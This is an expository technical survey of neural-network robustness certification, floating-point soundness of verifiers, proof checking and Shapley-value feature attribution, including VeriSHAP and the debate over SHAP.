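*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) certifies the predictions of six networks by bounding how fast their margins can change. If a margin starts above L·ε and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it stays positive within a distance ε. In the example network, L is √3 because each of the three features can change the margin at a rate of 1. The margin at (0.5, 0.5, 1) is 1.4, so the prediction cannot change within a distance of about 0.81.

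For each network, Murray gives the share of predictions that are certified and the share that are both certified and correct. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share that are certified but wrong. The table uses the figures for exact arithmetic.

| Task | Accuracy | Right answers certified | Wrong answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4% | 97% | 21% |
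| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.1% | 89% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 57.7% | 62% | 24% |
| EMNIST (characters), 47 classes | 83.6% | 85% | 40% |
| EMNIST (characters), 62 classes | 83.1% | 91% | 64% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 71.9% | 87% | 72% |

Correct predictions received certificates more often than incorrect ones on every task, so a certificate is some evidence that a prediction is correct. The evidence is weak on HIGGS, where 72% of all predictions and 76% of certified predictions are correct. With 500,000 test cases, this difference isn't due to sampling error. On MNIST, the corresponding figures are 98.4% and 99.6%.

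Letters that look alike in upper and lower case may be one source of certified mistakes in the two EMNIST rows. The 62-class version treats the two cases of these letters as different classes, while the 47-class version merges them. In the 62-class version, a network can consistently give a handwritten "c" the more common label and be wrong, and the stability of the prediction would not reveal the error. This probably explains part of the drop from 64% to 40%, although the two networks also differ in design and their datasets differ in how evenly they cover the classes.

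### Low margins as a warning

If wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, a small margin can serve as a warning. Kopetzki and Günnemann tested this on Fashion-MNIST, allowing each input feature to change by up to 0.005. Because the scores of wrong predictions were mostly negative or close to zero, they called a prediction reliable if its scores exceeded a threshold, which they chose on separate validation data. For comparison, they did the same with the softmax score, the probability the network assigns to its answer.

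| | Output-set score | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted as reliable | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Wrong predictions flagged as unreliable | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| All predictions judged correctly | 89.5% | 90.7% |

Kopetzki and Günnemann call the gain in flagged errors significant but don't report how many predictions they tested. A test of 440 predictions, 28 of them wrong, would reproduce all six percentages. In that test, the output-set score would have flagged 21 errors and raised 39 false alarms, compared with 20 errors and 33 false alarms for softmax. A larger test could have produced the same percentages, and chance would then be a less likely explanation for the gain.

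Each method ran at only one threshold, which would limit the comparison even in a large test. A stricter softmax threshold would flag more wrong predictions and also more right ones, so softmax might match the output bounds' figures exactly. The experiment supports the claim that output bounds warn of errors about as well as softmax does, but not that they do so better.

The overall percentages are also easy to misread. They imply that about 6% of the tested predictions were wrong, so a rule that accepted every prediction would have been right about 94% of the time, more often than either method. The warnings were still useful because, with either score, the error rate among accepted predictions was about 2%, compared with about 6% among all tested predictions.

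In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a radius as a warning signal. The radius is the largest amount by which every pixel can change while the network's answer provably stays the same. They found it by binary search, running a verifier on one radius at a time. On a digit classifier with about 100 neurons, a complete verifier took 11 seconds per query, too slow for use while a system is running. An incomplete verifier took less than a second. Apart from some zeros, its radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones, and they still separated right answers from wrong ones.

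On a larger digit classifier with 98.6% accuracy, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. Among 10,000 images, this network makes about 140 mistakes, so the rule would catch about 100 of them but also reject about 300 correct answers. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the rule works, because they come from only 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and the threshold suits those same images.

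*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) makes a more demanding comparison between the radius and softmax. It estimates the radius with adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to the input that alters the answer. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the radius, whereas a certificate gives a lower limit, so the results apply to distance to the boundary as a signal and not directly to certificates. Yan and Weng measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which avoids having to choose a threshold. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 0.959 with the radius and 0.937 with softmax. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, softmax did better, with 0.868 against 0.847 for the radius.

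Training for robustness makes the radius harder to interpret, because it moves wrong answers away from the boundary as well as right ones. When Yan and Weng trained one network on adversarial examples, the median radius grew to 3.7 times its former size for right answers and 2.9 times for wrong ones, but the radius separated the two groups no better than before. The same kind of training did improve the separation on a larger network, from 0.926 to 0.955. A radius threshold that works for one network is therefore a poor guide for another, even on the same data.

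Margin and softmax may still catch different mistakes. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) compared the two on classifiers that predict by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and found very little correlation between certified radius and softmax score. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) treats robustness and uncertainty as complementary signs of reliability, and proposes that combining them should work better than using either alone. However, robustness there means how far the model, rather than the input, could change before the prediction changes, as *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains.

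### Which wrong answers are possible

The score s_b refers to one rival class at a time, so it can show which classes a network is vulnerable to confusing. Kopetzki and Günnemann used it on a classifier that assigns samples of breast tissue to six classes from nine measurements. The creators of the data consider it crucial to tell carcinoma from three benign classes (fibroadenoma, mastopathy and glandular tissue) and much less important to tell these three from one another. The network's weaknesses matched these priorities, since small changes to the input could change a prediction from one of these benign classes to another, but carcinoma predictions were robust against every other class.

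For a doctor, this is more useful than a single verdict of "not robust". The evidence is limited, though, because the evaluation used 30 samples, five for each class. A certificate for five carcinoma samples covers all inputs near those five, but not inputs near other samples.

In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) loosen the robustness property that a network must satisfy. A designer specifies which groups of labels need a safety margin between them and which don't. In their experiments, networks trained for the relaxed property rejected fewer inputs and reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained for the standard one. This is partly because the relaxed property is easier to satisfy, which is reasonable where the omitted distinctions don't matter.

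Kopetzki and Günnemann also used the scores to infer what a network had learned. On Fashion-MNIST, pullovers were less robust against tops and coats than against trousers, dresses, sandals, bags and boots. They concluded that the network had extracted the shape of the garments and learned its importance. However, the scores indicate only which classes are close together for the network, not why. They fit this explanation, but they would also fit a network that relied on the presence of sleeves or on the total bright area, both of which pullovers and coats share.

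### Predictions of numbers

A model that predicts a number has no predicted class to check for changes, so Kopetzki and Günnemann measured the width of its output set, the distance between the largest and smallest values the output can take. They first rescaled all inputs and outputs to a common spread. They counted a model as robust if no output's width exceeded the width of the input set.

The width of the output bounds measures how sensitive a prediction is to changes in the inputs, not how accurate it is. A model that always returned the same number would have a width of zero, however wrong its predictions were. A perfect model can also fail a limit on width. Suppose the true output is (x1 + … + x5)/√5, where the five features are independent and each feature, like the output, has a standard deviation of 1. If every feature ranges over an interval of width w, the output ranges over √5w,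 or about 2.2w, so a model that reproduced this rule exactly would fail any limit below that.

This may be why training for narrow output sets reduced accuracy. Kopetzki and Günnemann added a penalty for excess width to the training objective, which did shrink the output sets. But the test error rose from 0.12 to 0.18 on data about the noise of aircraft wing sections, and from 0.20 to 0.24 on data about abalone, a shellfish. They describe this as no significant loss of accuracy, but the 50% increase in error on the wing data is a large loss to accept for narrower outputs.

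### Guarantees over a whole operating region

All of these guarantees start from a known input, but an engineer usually wants a guarantee for every situation the system will operate in, including untested ones. No useful classifier is robust everywhere, so proving robustness at every input cannot provide that guarantee. Every continuous network that gives more than one answer has inputs where the slightest change can alter the answer, such as (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) in the example, where the margin is exactly zero.

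Liu, Chen and colleagues define global robustness only for inputs that a person could recognise and that the network classifies correctly. This excludes inputs for which the prediction may reasonably change. The restriction also makes the property almost impossible to verify, because no formula separates recognisable inputs from the many other possible inputs.

Engineers can avoid this problem when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver set out ten properties for these networks. One property specifies a range for each input, covering cases where the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, with both aircraft moving fast. The network must never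 advise "clear of conflict" for any inputs within those ranges.

Unlike a local guarantee, a proof of this property gives some evidence of correctness, because a person has decided in advance which answers are acceptable. How much evidence it gives depends on how fully that person specified them. This property excludes only one of the five possible pieces of advice, so a network that advised a turn into the intruder's path would still satisfy it.

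Sets of images are harder to specify. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined a network developed by Audi that looks at a camera image and computes the next point for a car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but no one knows how to write "the road bends to the right" as a set of limits on pixel values.

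They therefore trained a second, small network to recognise such images. Its input is the neuron values in one of the main network's last layers, so a verifier can ignore the earlier layers. It only has to check whether these neurons can take values for which the small network detects a right-hand bend and the main network's output is to go far left.

The result depends on which neuron values the verification includes. If it includes every value that arbitrary pixels could produce, it finds counterexamples that look nothing like a road, such as images without texture. Cheng and colleagues instead used the ranges found in the training data, both for the neuron values and for the differences between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car must warn when the values leave those ranges, because the proof no longer applies.

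The researchers used this method to prove the property about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the small network did little better than chance, probably because the last layers had discarded information that was irrelevant to steering.

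The successful proof doesn't cover images of right-hand bends that the small network fails to recognise, even when the monitor finds every neuron value within the usual range. Cheng and colleagues therefore call the result a statistical guarantee. The probability that it doesn't cover a bend is the probability that the small network misses that bend, which they don't estimate for the Audi network. The proof is exact about the two networks together, but ordinary testing is needed to show how well it applies to actual roads.

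### From the model to the running program

Because of rounding, the order of a program's arithmetic steps can change its result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24. If the program subtracts first, the result is 1. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, in which the order makes no difference.

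Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding error can invalidate a certificate in practice. They looked for inputs almost exactly at the certified distance from the boundary, where a tiny error can change the result, and found cases in which the network's actual output contradicted what two verifiers had certified. Rounding can also affect the certificate itself. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius that a method defines mathematically from the one its program computes, which can be too large.

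Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier practically sound only if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. A verifier that made no rounding errors could still fail this test, since its proofs would apply to the network computed in exact arithmetic and not to the program.

To demonstrate the gap, researchers hid a switch in a digit classifier. One neuron adds constants whose total depends on the number format or the order of addition, and that total determines whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. In one version, the network's accuracy was 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time, on the same graphics processor with the same software.

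Szász and colleagues then tested ten set-ups of well-known verifiers, including several based on CROWN and DeepPoly. All ten missed both the switch that responds to the number format and the hardest of the switches that respond to the order of addition. The failure on number formats is more worrying, because changing from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers is routine. None of the eight environments they tried triggered the hardest order-based switch, although a different one could. They offer no remedy, but note that bound propagation would be sound for a program that always adds in the same order, if the verifier copied that order and its rounding exactly.

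These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so they don't show how much rounding matters for a normally trained one. Murray's results suggest that it matters very little at ordinary radii. Three normally trained image classifiers had false certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search over all the certified test images found none at the standard radii of 0.14 to 0.3.

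Murray then changed the weights of a digit classifier to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the next layer. This leaves the exact function almost the same but magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. Accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and a certifier using exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The exact proof is therefore good evidence about the program for someone who trained the network and knows its weights, but not for someone who downloaded it from a stranger.

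Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding error by calculating how far rounding could move the outputs and requiring the margin to exceed that amount as well. This lowered the share of certified predictions only from 95.7% to 95.5% on the digit classifier. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, although measuring the network's behaviour in higher precision beforehand raised it to 33.0%. The method assumes standard rounding rules, which some hardware doesn't follow.

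Another option is to analyse the program's code directly, with tools designed for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried eight such tools on 912 tasks. In the basic setting, CBMC settled the most tasks correctly, 371, but it got 121 wrong. ESBMC settled 162 and made no mistakes. This approach rightly checks the code itself, but so far no tool has correctly settled even half of the tasks in that setting.

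### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Even if the exact network is the right thing to analyse, the verifier may contain errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier certifier declared an answer robust at any radius whenever all the logits were equal. The margins are then zero, so the answer is as fragile as it can be, and an attacker who knew the weights could search for inputs that produced equal logits. In response, they wrote a certifier and proved its code correct. This certifier later gave wrong results on Murray's altered networks, because its proof assumes that the network computes exactly.

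Their certifier is small enough for such a proof. A general verifier is a large program tuned for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying one directly as nearly infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output its proof for a much simpler program to check.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how this works. The verifier records the cases into which it split the problem, and for each case it supplies a reason why no counterexample can exist there. The reason is often a way of adding up inequalities to reach a contradiction. The example network allows a complete proof of this kind. With x3 fixed at 1, suppose class b ties or wins somewhere in the case x1 ≥ x2:

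```
1.4 − x1 + x2  ≤  0     (the margin is not positive)
      x1       ≤  1     (limit of the input set)
         − x2  ≤  0     (limit of the input set)
----------------------
1.4            ≤  1     (sum of the three lines)
```

The last line is false, so no such input exists. Swapping x1 and x2 settles the other case. A checker only needs to confirm that the two cases cover the input set, that the inequalities come from the network, and that the addition is right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the inequalities.

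The checker must also be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the original checker for Marabou, a verifier that produces such proofs, used floating-point arithmetic and so had the same weakness as the programs it was meant to check. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the rule that justifies adding inequalities as above.

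Such proofs can be very long because each case may need its own argument, and a method that always kept them short would settle a major open problem in the theory of computation. Checking a proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it does not answer the objection of Szász and colleagues, because the proof still establishes a fact about exact arithmetic.

### Standards and certification

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. In the same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace reported on ForMuLA, a joint project that examined how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft. Its test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings.

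DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, lets developers of conventional software replace some tests with formal analysis. If they prove a property of the source code and want the proof to count for the program on board, they must also show that translation into machine code preserves the property. For a neural network, the corresponding step would be to show that a margin proved in exact arithmetic stays positive on the aircraft's hardware.

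## Measuring the influence of each input feature with output bounds

Researchers find out which features an output depends on by comparing several output sets for the same prediction, each with different features free to vary. The comparison is simple when features act separately, but when they interact, as x1 and x2 do in the example, several reasonable definitions of influence give different answers.

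### Ranking features by the width of the output

Kopetzki and Günnemann measure a feature's influence by letting it vary widely while every other feature can change by only 0.01. They compute the output set, repeat this for each feature, and rank the features by the size of their output sets.

The example starts from (0.5, 0.5, 1) and varies one feature at a time from 0 to 1, with the others fixed. Varying x1 moves the margin between 0.9 and 1.4, a width of 0.5, and varying x2 does the same. Varying x3 moves it between 0.4 and 1.4, a width of 1.0, so x3 ranks first. The network predicts class a throughout, so even a feature with a large width, to which the output is sensitive, may not be able to change the prediction on its own.

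Loose bounds can distort such a ranking. Interval arithmetic doubles the widths for x1 and x2, so all three features tie at 1.0. Kopetzki and Günnemann ranked features by over-approximations, so a feature could rank too high because its bounds were loose. Lower and upper bounds on each width would settle the order. Running the example network at x3 = 0 and x3 = 1 shows that the width for x3 is at least 1.0, while linear bounds show that the width for x1 is at most 0.5.

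A classifier has several logits, so Kopetzki and Günnemann need a measure of size for sets with several dimensions. They enclose each piece of the output set in a box, multiply the box's side lengths, take the d-th root for d logits, and add up the results. The product is zero whenever one logit doesn't change. In the example, x3 affects only logit a and x1 affects only logit b, so every feature would score zero if the other features were held exactly fixed. Letting the other features change by 0.01 prevents this, but also affects the score. Taking the root before adding distorts the score too, because cutting a square into four equal squares doubles its total size. A feature can therefore score higher just because it switches more ReLUs between phases. Measuring the width of the margin would avoid both problems.

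They tried the method on a network that assigns wines to three classes from 13 measurements. They compared it with integrated gradients, which adds up the output's gradient along a line from a baseline input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input. For wines of one class, the output sets ranked feature f7 first in about half the samples, f12 in about 30%, f6 in about 20% and f9 in about 10%. Integrated gradients ranked only three of these four features first, while LIME ranked five different features first. The test set had 30 wines, balanced across the classes, so the percentages probably describe about ten wines.

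Kopetzki and Günnemann conclude that their rankings fall between those of the other two methods in complexity, meaning the number of different features that appear in each of the top places. Complexity doesn't measure accuracy, since a method that named the same feature every time would have the simplest rankings and could still be wrong. Nobody knows which features this network depends on, so methods could agree because they share an error or disagree because they measure different things.

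### Features that act together

Varying one feature at a time can miss a feature's influence, even in a simple function. Suppose the output is the larger of x1 and x2, and both are 1. Lowering either one alone doesn't change the output, so each has a width of zero, even though the output depends only on x1 and x2.

EVA, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead holds some features fixed, lets all the others vary, and uses a verifier's bounds to measure how much fixing those features improves the worst case. They presented it as the first explanation method to cover every change within a region, whereas earlier methods sampled changes. In the running example, EVA agrees with the widths. The lowest margin over the whole cube is −0.6, and it rises by 1.0 if x3 stays at 1 but by only 0.5 if x1 or x2 stays at 0.5.

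EVA detects the influence of x1 and x2 when the output is the larger of the two, since holding either at 1 raises the lowest possible output from 0 to 1. But it misses their influence when the output is the smaller of the two, because with either one held at 1, the other can still bring the output down to 0. The table gives each feature's score at the input (1, 1).

| Output | Width when one feature varies | Gain when one feature stays fixed | Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) |
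|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Shapley values, in the last column, avoid both zeros by averaging over the different situations in which a feature can change. But the averaging gives the two functions the same scores, even though the first needs only one high feature and the second needs both.

### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

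Shapley values come from the game theory of the 1950s, where they divide the proceeds of a game among its players. SHAP, a tool that Lundberg and Lee released in 2017, made them a standard way of explaining predictions. The calculation starts from a baseline input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. It records how much the output changes when feature i switches, and averages this change over all possible orders. If a coalition S is the set of features already switched, and v(S) is the output at that point, the value for feature i among n features is

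```
φi = sum over all S without i of  w(S) · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

w(S) = |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!
```

The weight w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

For the example input (0.5, 0.5, 1), the table gives the margin with x3 at its baseline value of 0. Changing x3 to 1 adds 1 to every entry.

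| Features switched | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| x1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| x2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With baseline (0, 0, 0), switching x1 lowers the margin by 0.5 if x2 hasn't switched yet and raises it by 0.5 if it has. The two cases are equally common, so the Shapley value of x1 is 0. The same is true of x2, and the Shapley values are (0, 0, 1). With baseline (1, 0, 0), switching either x1 or x2 always brings the two features 0.5 closer together, so the values are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

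Both results are exact, but they use different baselines. The values (0, 0, 1) account for the difference between the margin of 1.4 and the margin of 0.4 at (0, 0, 0), while (0.5, 0.5, 1) account for the difference between 1.4 and the margin of −0.6 at (1, 0, 0). The baseline (1, 0, 0) suits a person who wants to know why the network chose class a over b, because the network predicts b there, whereas it already predicts a at (0, 0, 0).

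The choice of baseline can be hard to justify. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. With an all-zeros baseline, the value for being male is 0 under one way of coding gender and −10 under another, although the model makes the same predictions. Using the average person as the baseline removes this dependence. But height and weight then get a value of 0 for anyone of average height and weight, however strongly the model uses them.

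SHAP usually averages v(S) over many background inputs instead of using a single baseline. This makes the comparison less arbitrary, but someone must still choose the background. If the background covers the example's whole cube evenly, the Shapley values are (1/6, 1/6, 1/2).

### Bounding Shapley values

With n features there are 2^n coalitions, and ExactSHAP, the standard exact program, goes through all of them. Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard, which means it is roughly as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle when finding even one is difficult. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, May 2026) describes VeriSHAP, an algorithm that bounds many coalitions at once.

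To bound the value for feature i, VeriSHAP starts with one group that contains every coalition of the other features. It represents a coalition as a list of numbers, one for each feature, with 1 for the actual value and 0 for the baseline value. Letting each number range from 0 to 1 turns the group into an ordinary input set. Bound propagation then gives lower and upper limits on how much feature i can change the output for any coalition in the group. If there are many background inputs, VeriSHAP computes limits for each and averages them.

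Each group also needs a weight. If every coalition in a group must include r particular features and leave out q others, the group's total weight is

```
r! · q! / (r + q + 1)!
```

This weight is the probability that, in a random order, the r features all come before i and the q features all come after it. The remaining features don't affect the weight, so the algorithm never has to list the coalitions in a group. It multiplies each group's limits by the group's weight and adds the results to get guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the Shapley value.

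If these bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits groups of coalitions, starting with those that contribute most to the gap. Each split includes one more feature in one half and leaves it out of the other. This is branch and bound applied to coalitions. It must end because a group with only one coalition has an exact result, but in the worst case it examines every coalition separately.

For x1 in the example, with baseline (0, 0, 0), one split is enough:

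```
                          weight    change from x1    weighted change
before    all coalitions    1       −0.5 to 0.5       −0.5 to 0.5
after     without x2       1/2      −0.5              −0.25
          with x2          1/2       0.5               0.25

sum =  0
```

The algorithm doesn't have to split on x3, because the terms in x3 cancel in linear bounds. For x3 itself, the change is 1 in every coalition, so the first bounds are exact. The first bounds are also exact for every feature of a linear model. VeriSHAP is therefore fastest when a few splits are enough to make a feature's contribution nearly linear.

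### What VeriSHAP computed

In the largest exact calculation, VeriSHAP explained a digit classifier's score for "4" on an image of a "2". Boetius and colleagues divided the image into an 8×8 grid of patches, which gives 2^64 coalitions, more than 10^19. After 25 seconds the bounds showed which patches mattered, and after 34 seconds VeriSHAP had found the exact values. This was possible because the output was provably the same for many coalitions. The all-black baseline probably helped, because switching an already black patch to the baseline doesn't change it.

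Boetius and colleagues also ran VeriSHAP on ordinary tabular data, using 100 background inputs. The table gives median times over ten predictions. A dash means the program ran out of memory or reached its ten-minute limit.

| Data | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
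| Mushrooms | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

ExactSHAP was faster on small problems but ran out of memory beyond 20 features. VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 2^25 coalitions and bounds for up to 2^60.

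The percentages are fractions of the network's output, not of the Shapley value. If the 60 sonar features shared the output equally, each would get less than 2% of it, so a value known only to within 10% of the output might be positive or negative. A longer run on one sonar prediction narrowed this to 1.13% after 400 seconds, which is still large compared with an average share. These bounds can identify a few dominant features, but they may be too wide to rank the rest.

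VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds on three other data sets, which covered hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56 features) and online news (58 features). The lung cancer network has only eight hidden neurons, compared with 64 in the sonar network, so network size doesn't explain the failure. On the mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues trained networks with up to 32,768 hidden neurons and found that the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. The width of the first bounds predicted the difficulty much better than network size did, so a user can tell early whether a run is likely to succeed.

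Most people who use Shapley values estimate them from a sample of coalitions, and comparing these estimates with exact values reveals their errors. On the mushroom, credit default and car data, KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, and the newer TreeMSR both ran out of memory before matching VeriSHAP's accuracy. A single estimate takes much less time than running VeriSHAP, but it doesn't show how large its error is. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure its spread took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

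The exact values also made it possible to compare the estimators with one another. LeverageSHAP, which chooses its coalitions more carefully, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, consistent with earlier tests on smaller problems. TreeMSR's accuracy varied greatly between data sets, a weakness that had not appeared in tests on models made of decision trees. An estimator's accuracy on tree models is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on neural networks.

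### The dispute over Shapley values

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that Shapley values can be seriously misleading explanations, even when computed exactly. Their argument uses sufficient explanations, which are sets of features that guarantee the prediction when held at their values. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that a sound measure of importance should give a feature a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant, and should never rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

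*Explainability is Not a Game* describes a small decision tree that breaks all of these rules. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction for every honours student is 1. Among the other students, it is 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so the other two features are irrelevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the Shapley values, averaged over all possible students:

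| Feature | Shapley value | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | Yes |
| Urban home | 0.08 | No |
| Studies sciences | −0.5 | No |

Honours status scores zero because its effects cancel. If nothing else is known about the student, learning their honours status lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1. If the student is known to study sciences, learning it raises the average from 0.5 to 1. In the running example, x1 and x2 are both relevant because holding both at 0.5 guarantees class a whatever x3 is, while holding only one does not. With baseline (0, 0, 0), a similar cancellation gives both a Shapley value of zero.

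The tree can be criticised as artificial, in particular because it averages class labels as if they were quantities. Setting the output to 1 when the tree predicts one activity and 0 otherwise does fix this example, giving honours status a value of 0.5 and the other two features 0. But this fix doesn't work in general. Suppose a yes-or-no function outputs "no" only when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. At the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees "yes", so x2 is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −1/8 if all four inputs are equally likely. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous function of two real-valued features in which the feature that determines the output scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 0.5.

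These examples prove that the mismatch can occur, but they don't show that it is common in trained networks. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how often functions have the problem.

The critics' argument would still apply if they defined a minimal explanation as a set with the fewest features possible, instead of a set from which no feature can be removed. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this change, but a feature that is irrelevant under the original definition is also irrelevant under the new one.

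A more basic reply is that the two methods measure different things. The student's Shapley values add up to −0.42, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average of 1.42. Studying sciences gets a negative value because science students have a lower average prediction than students in general. That is true of the tree, but it doesn't identify what guaranteed this student's prediction. The criticism therefore applies to anyone who reads a score of zero as proof that a feature didn't matter, but it doesn't show that the values divide the difference from the average incorrectly.

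*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) identifies a related weakness of single baselines. The Shapley values depend only on the network's outputs for inputs that combine actual values with baseline values. In the running example, with baseline (0, 0, 0), there are eight such inputs, and the network's outputs everywhere else could change without affecting the scores. The paper concludes that Shapley values computed this way are well defined only for features with two possible values, one in the input and the other in the baseline. That conclusion is too strong, since the formula always gives a definite answer, but the proof does show that eight points can't determine which features guarantee a prediction over the whole cube.

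The critics have since narrowed their criticism. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, trace the problem to the function v(S), not to Shapley's way of averaging. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise argue for keeping Shapley values under a new definition. In the corrected version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

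For the student, honours status gets the full score of 1. In the running example, x3 is a sufficient explanation by itself, and so are x1 and x2 together, which gives corrected scores of (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). These scores need no baseline, but they depend on which inputs the guarantee covers. They also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the margin, or by how much.

Each corrected score requires many checks of whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, and each check on a neural network is a verification problem. For complex models, the critics' tool nuSHAP therefore checks only a sample of inputs. A score of zero then shows only that the feature is irrelevant within the sample, but an input outside it could still make the feature matter.

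Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. They report essentially no correlation. This fits the digit images, where the average overlap was 0, but not a flower data set with four features, where it was 0.84. Even random rankings of four features would overlap somewhat, though. As with the wine data, we can't tell from the disagreement which ranking is right, because the tools define importance differently.

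Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that relied on SHAP. They quote a defence of SHAP that cites its effectiveness and its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and they answer that popularity can't establish rigour. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk given in July, Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with SHAP a myth. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but don't try to rebut it. They aim to compute the values of a widely used method exactly, and they suggest that future work could do the same for other definitions of v(S), including the corrected one.

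## Input features that guarantee a prediction

A sufficient explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction as long as the other features stay within a chosen range. The critics of Shapley values use these explanations as their standard. The main advantage of a sufficient explanation over a ranking of features is that a verifier can prove the guarantee. The same prediction can have several sufficient explanations, though, and each depends on the range chosen for the other features.

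### Sufficient, minimal and smallest

Let v be the input that the network classified, c its prediction and I the input set. A set of features S is a sufficient explanation if

```
for every x in I:  if x agrees with v on every feature in S,
                   the network predicts c for x
```

In other words, every margin must stay positive over the inputs in I that match v on S.

The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a minimal explanation, which stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, or a smallest one, which has the fewest features possible. Every smallest explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation can have more features than a smallest one.

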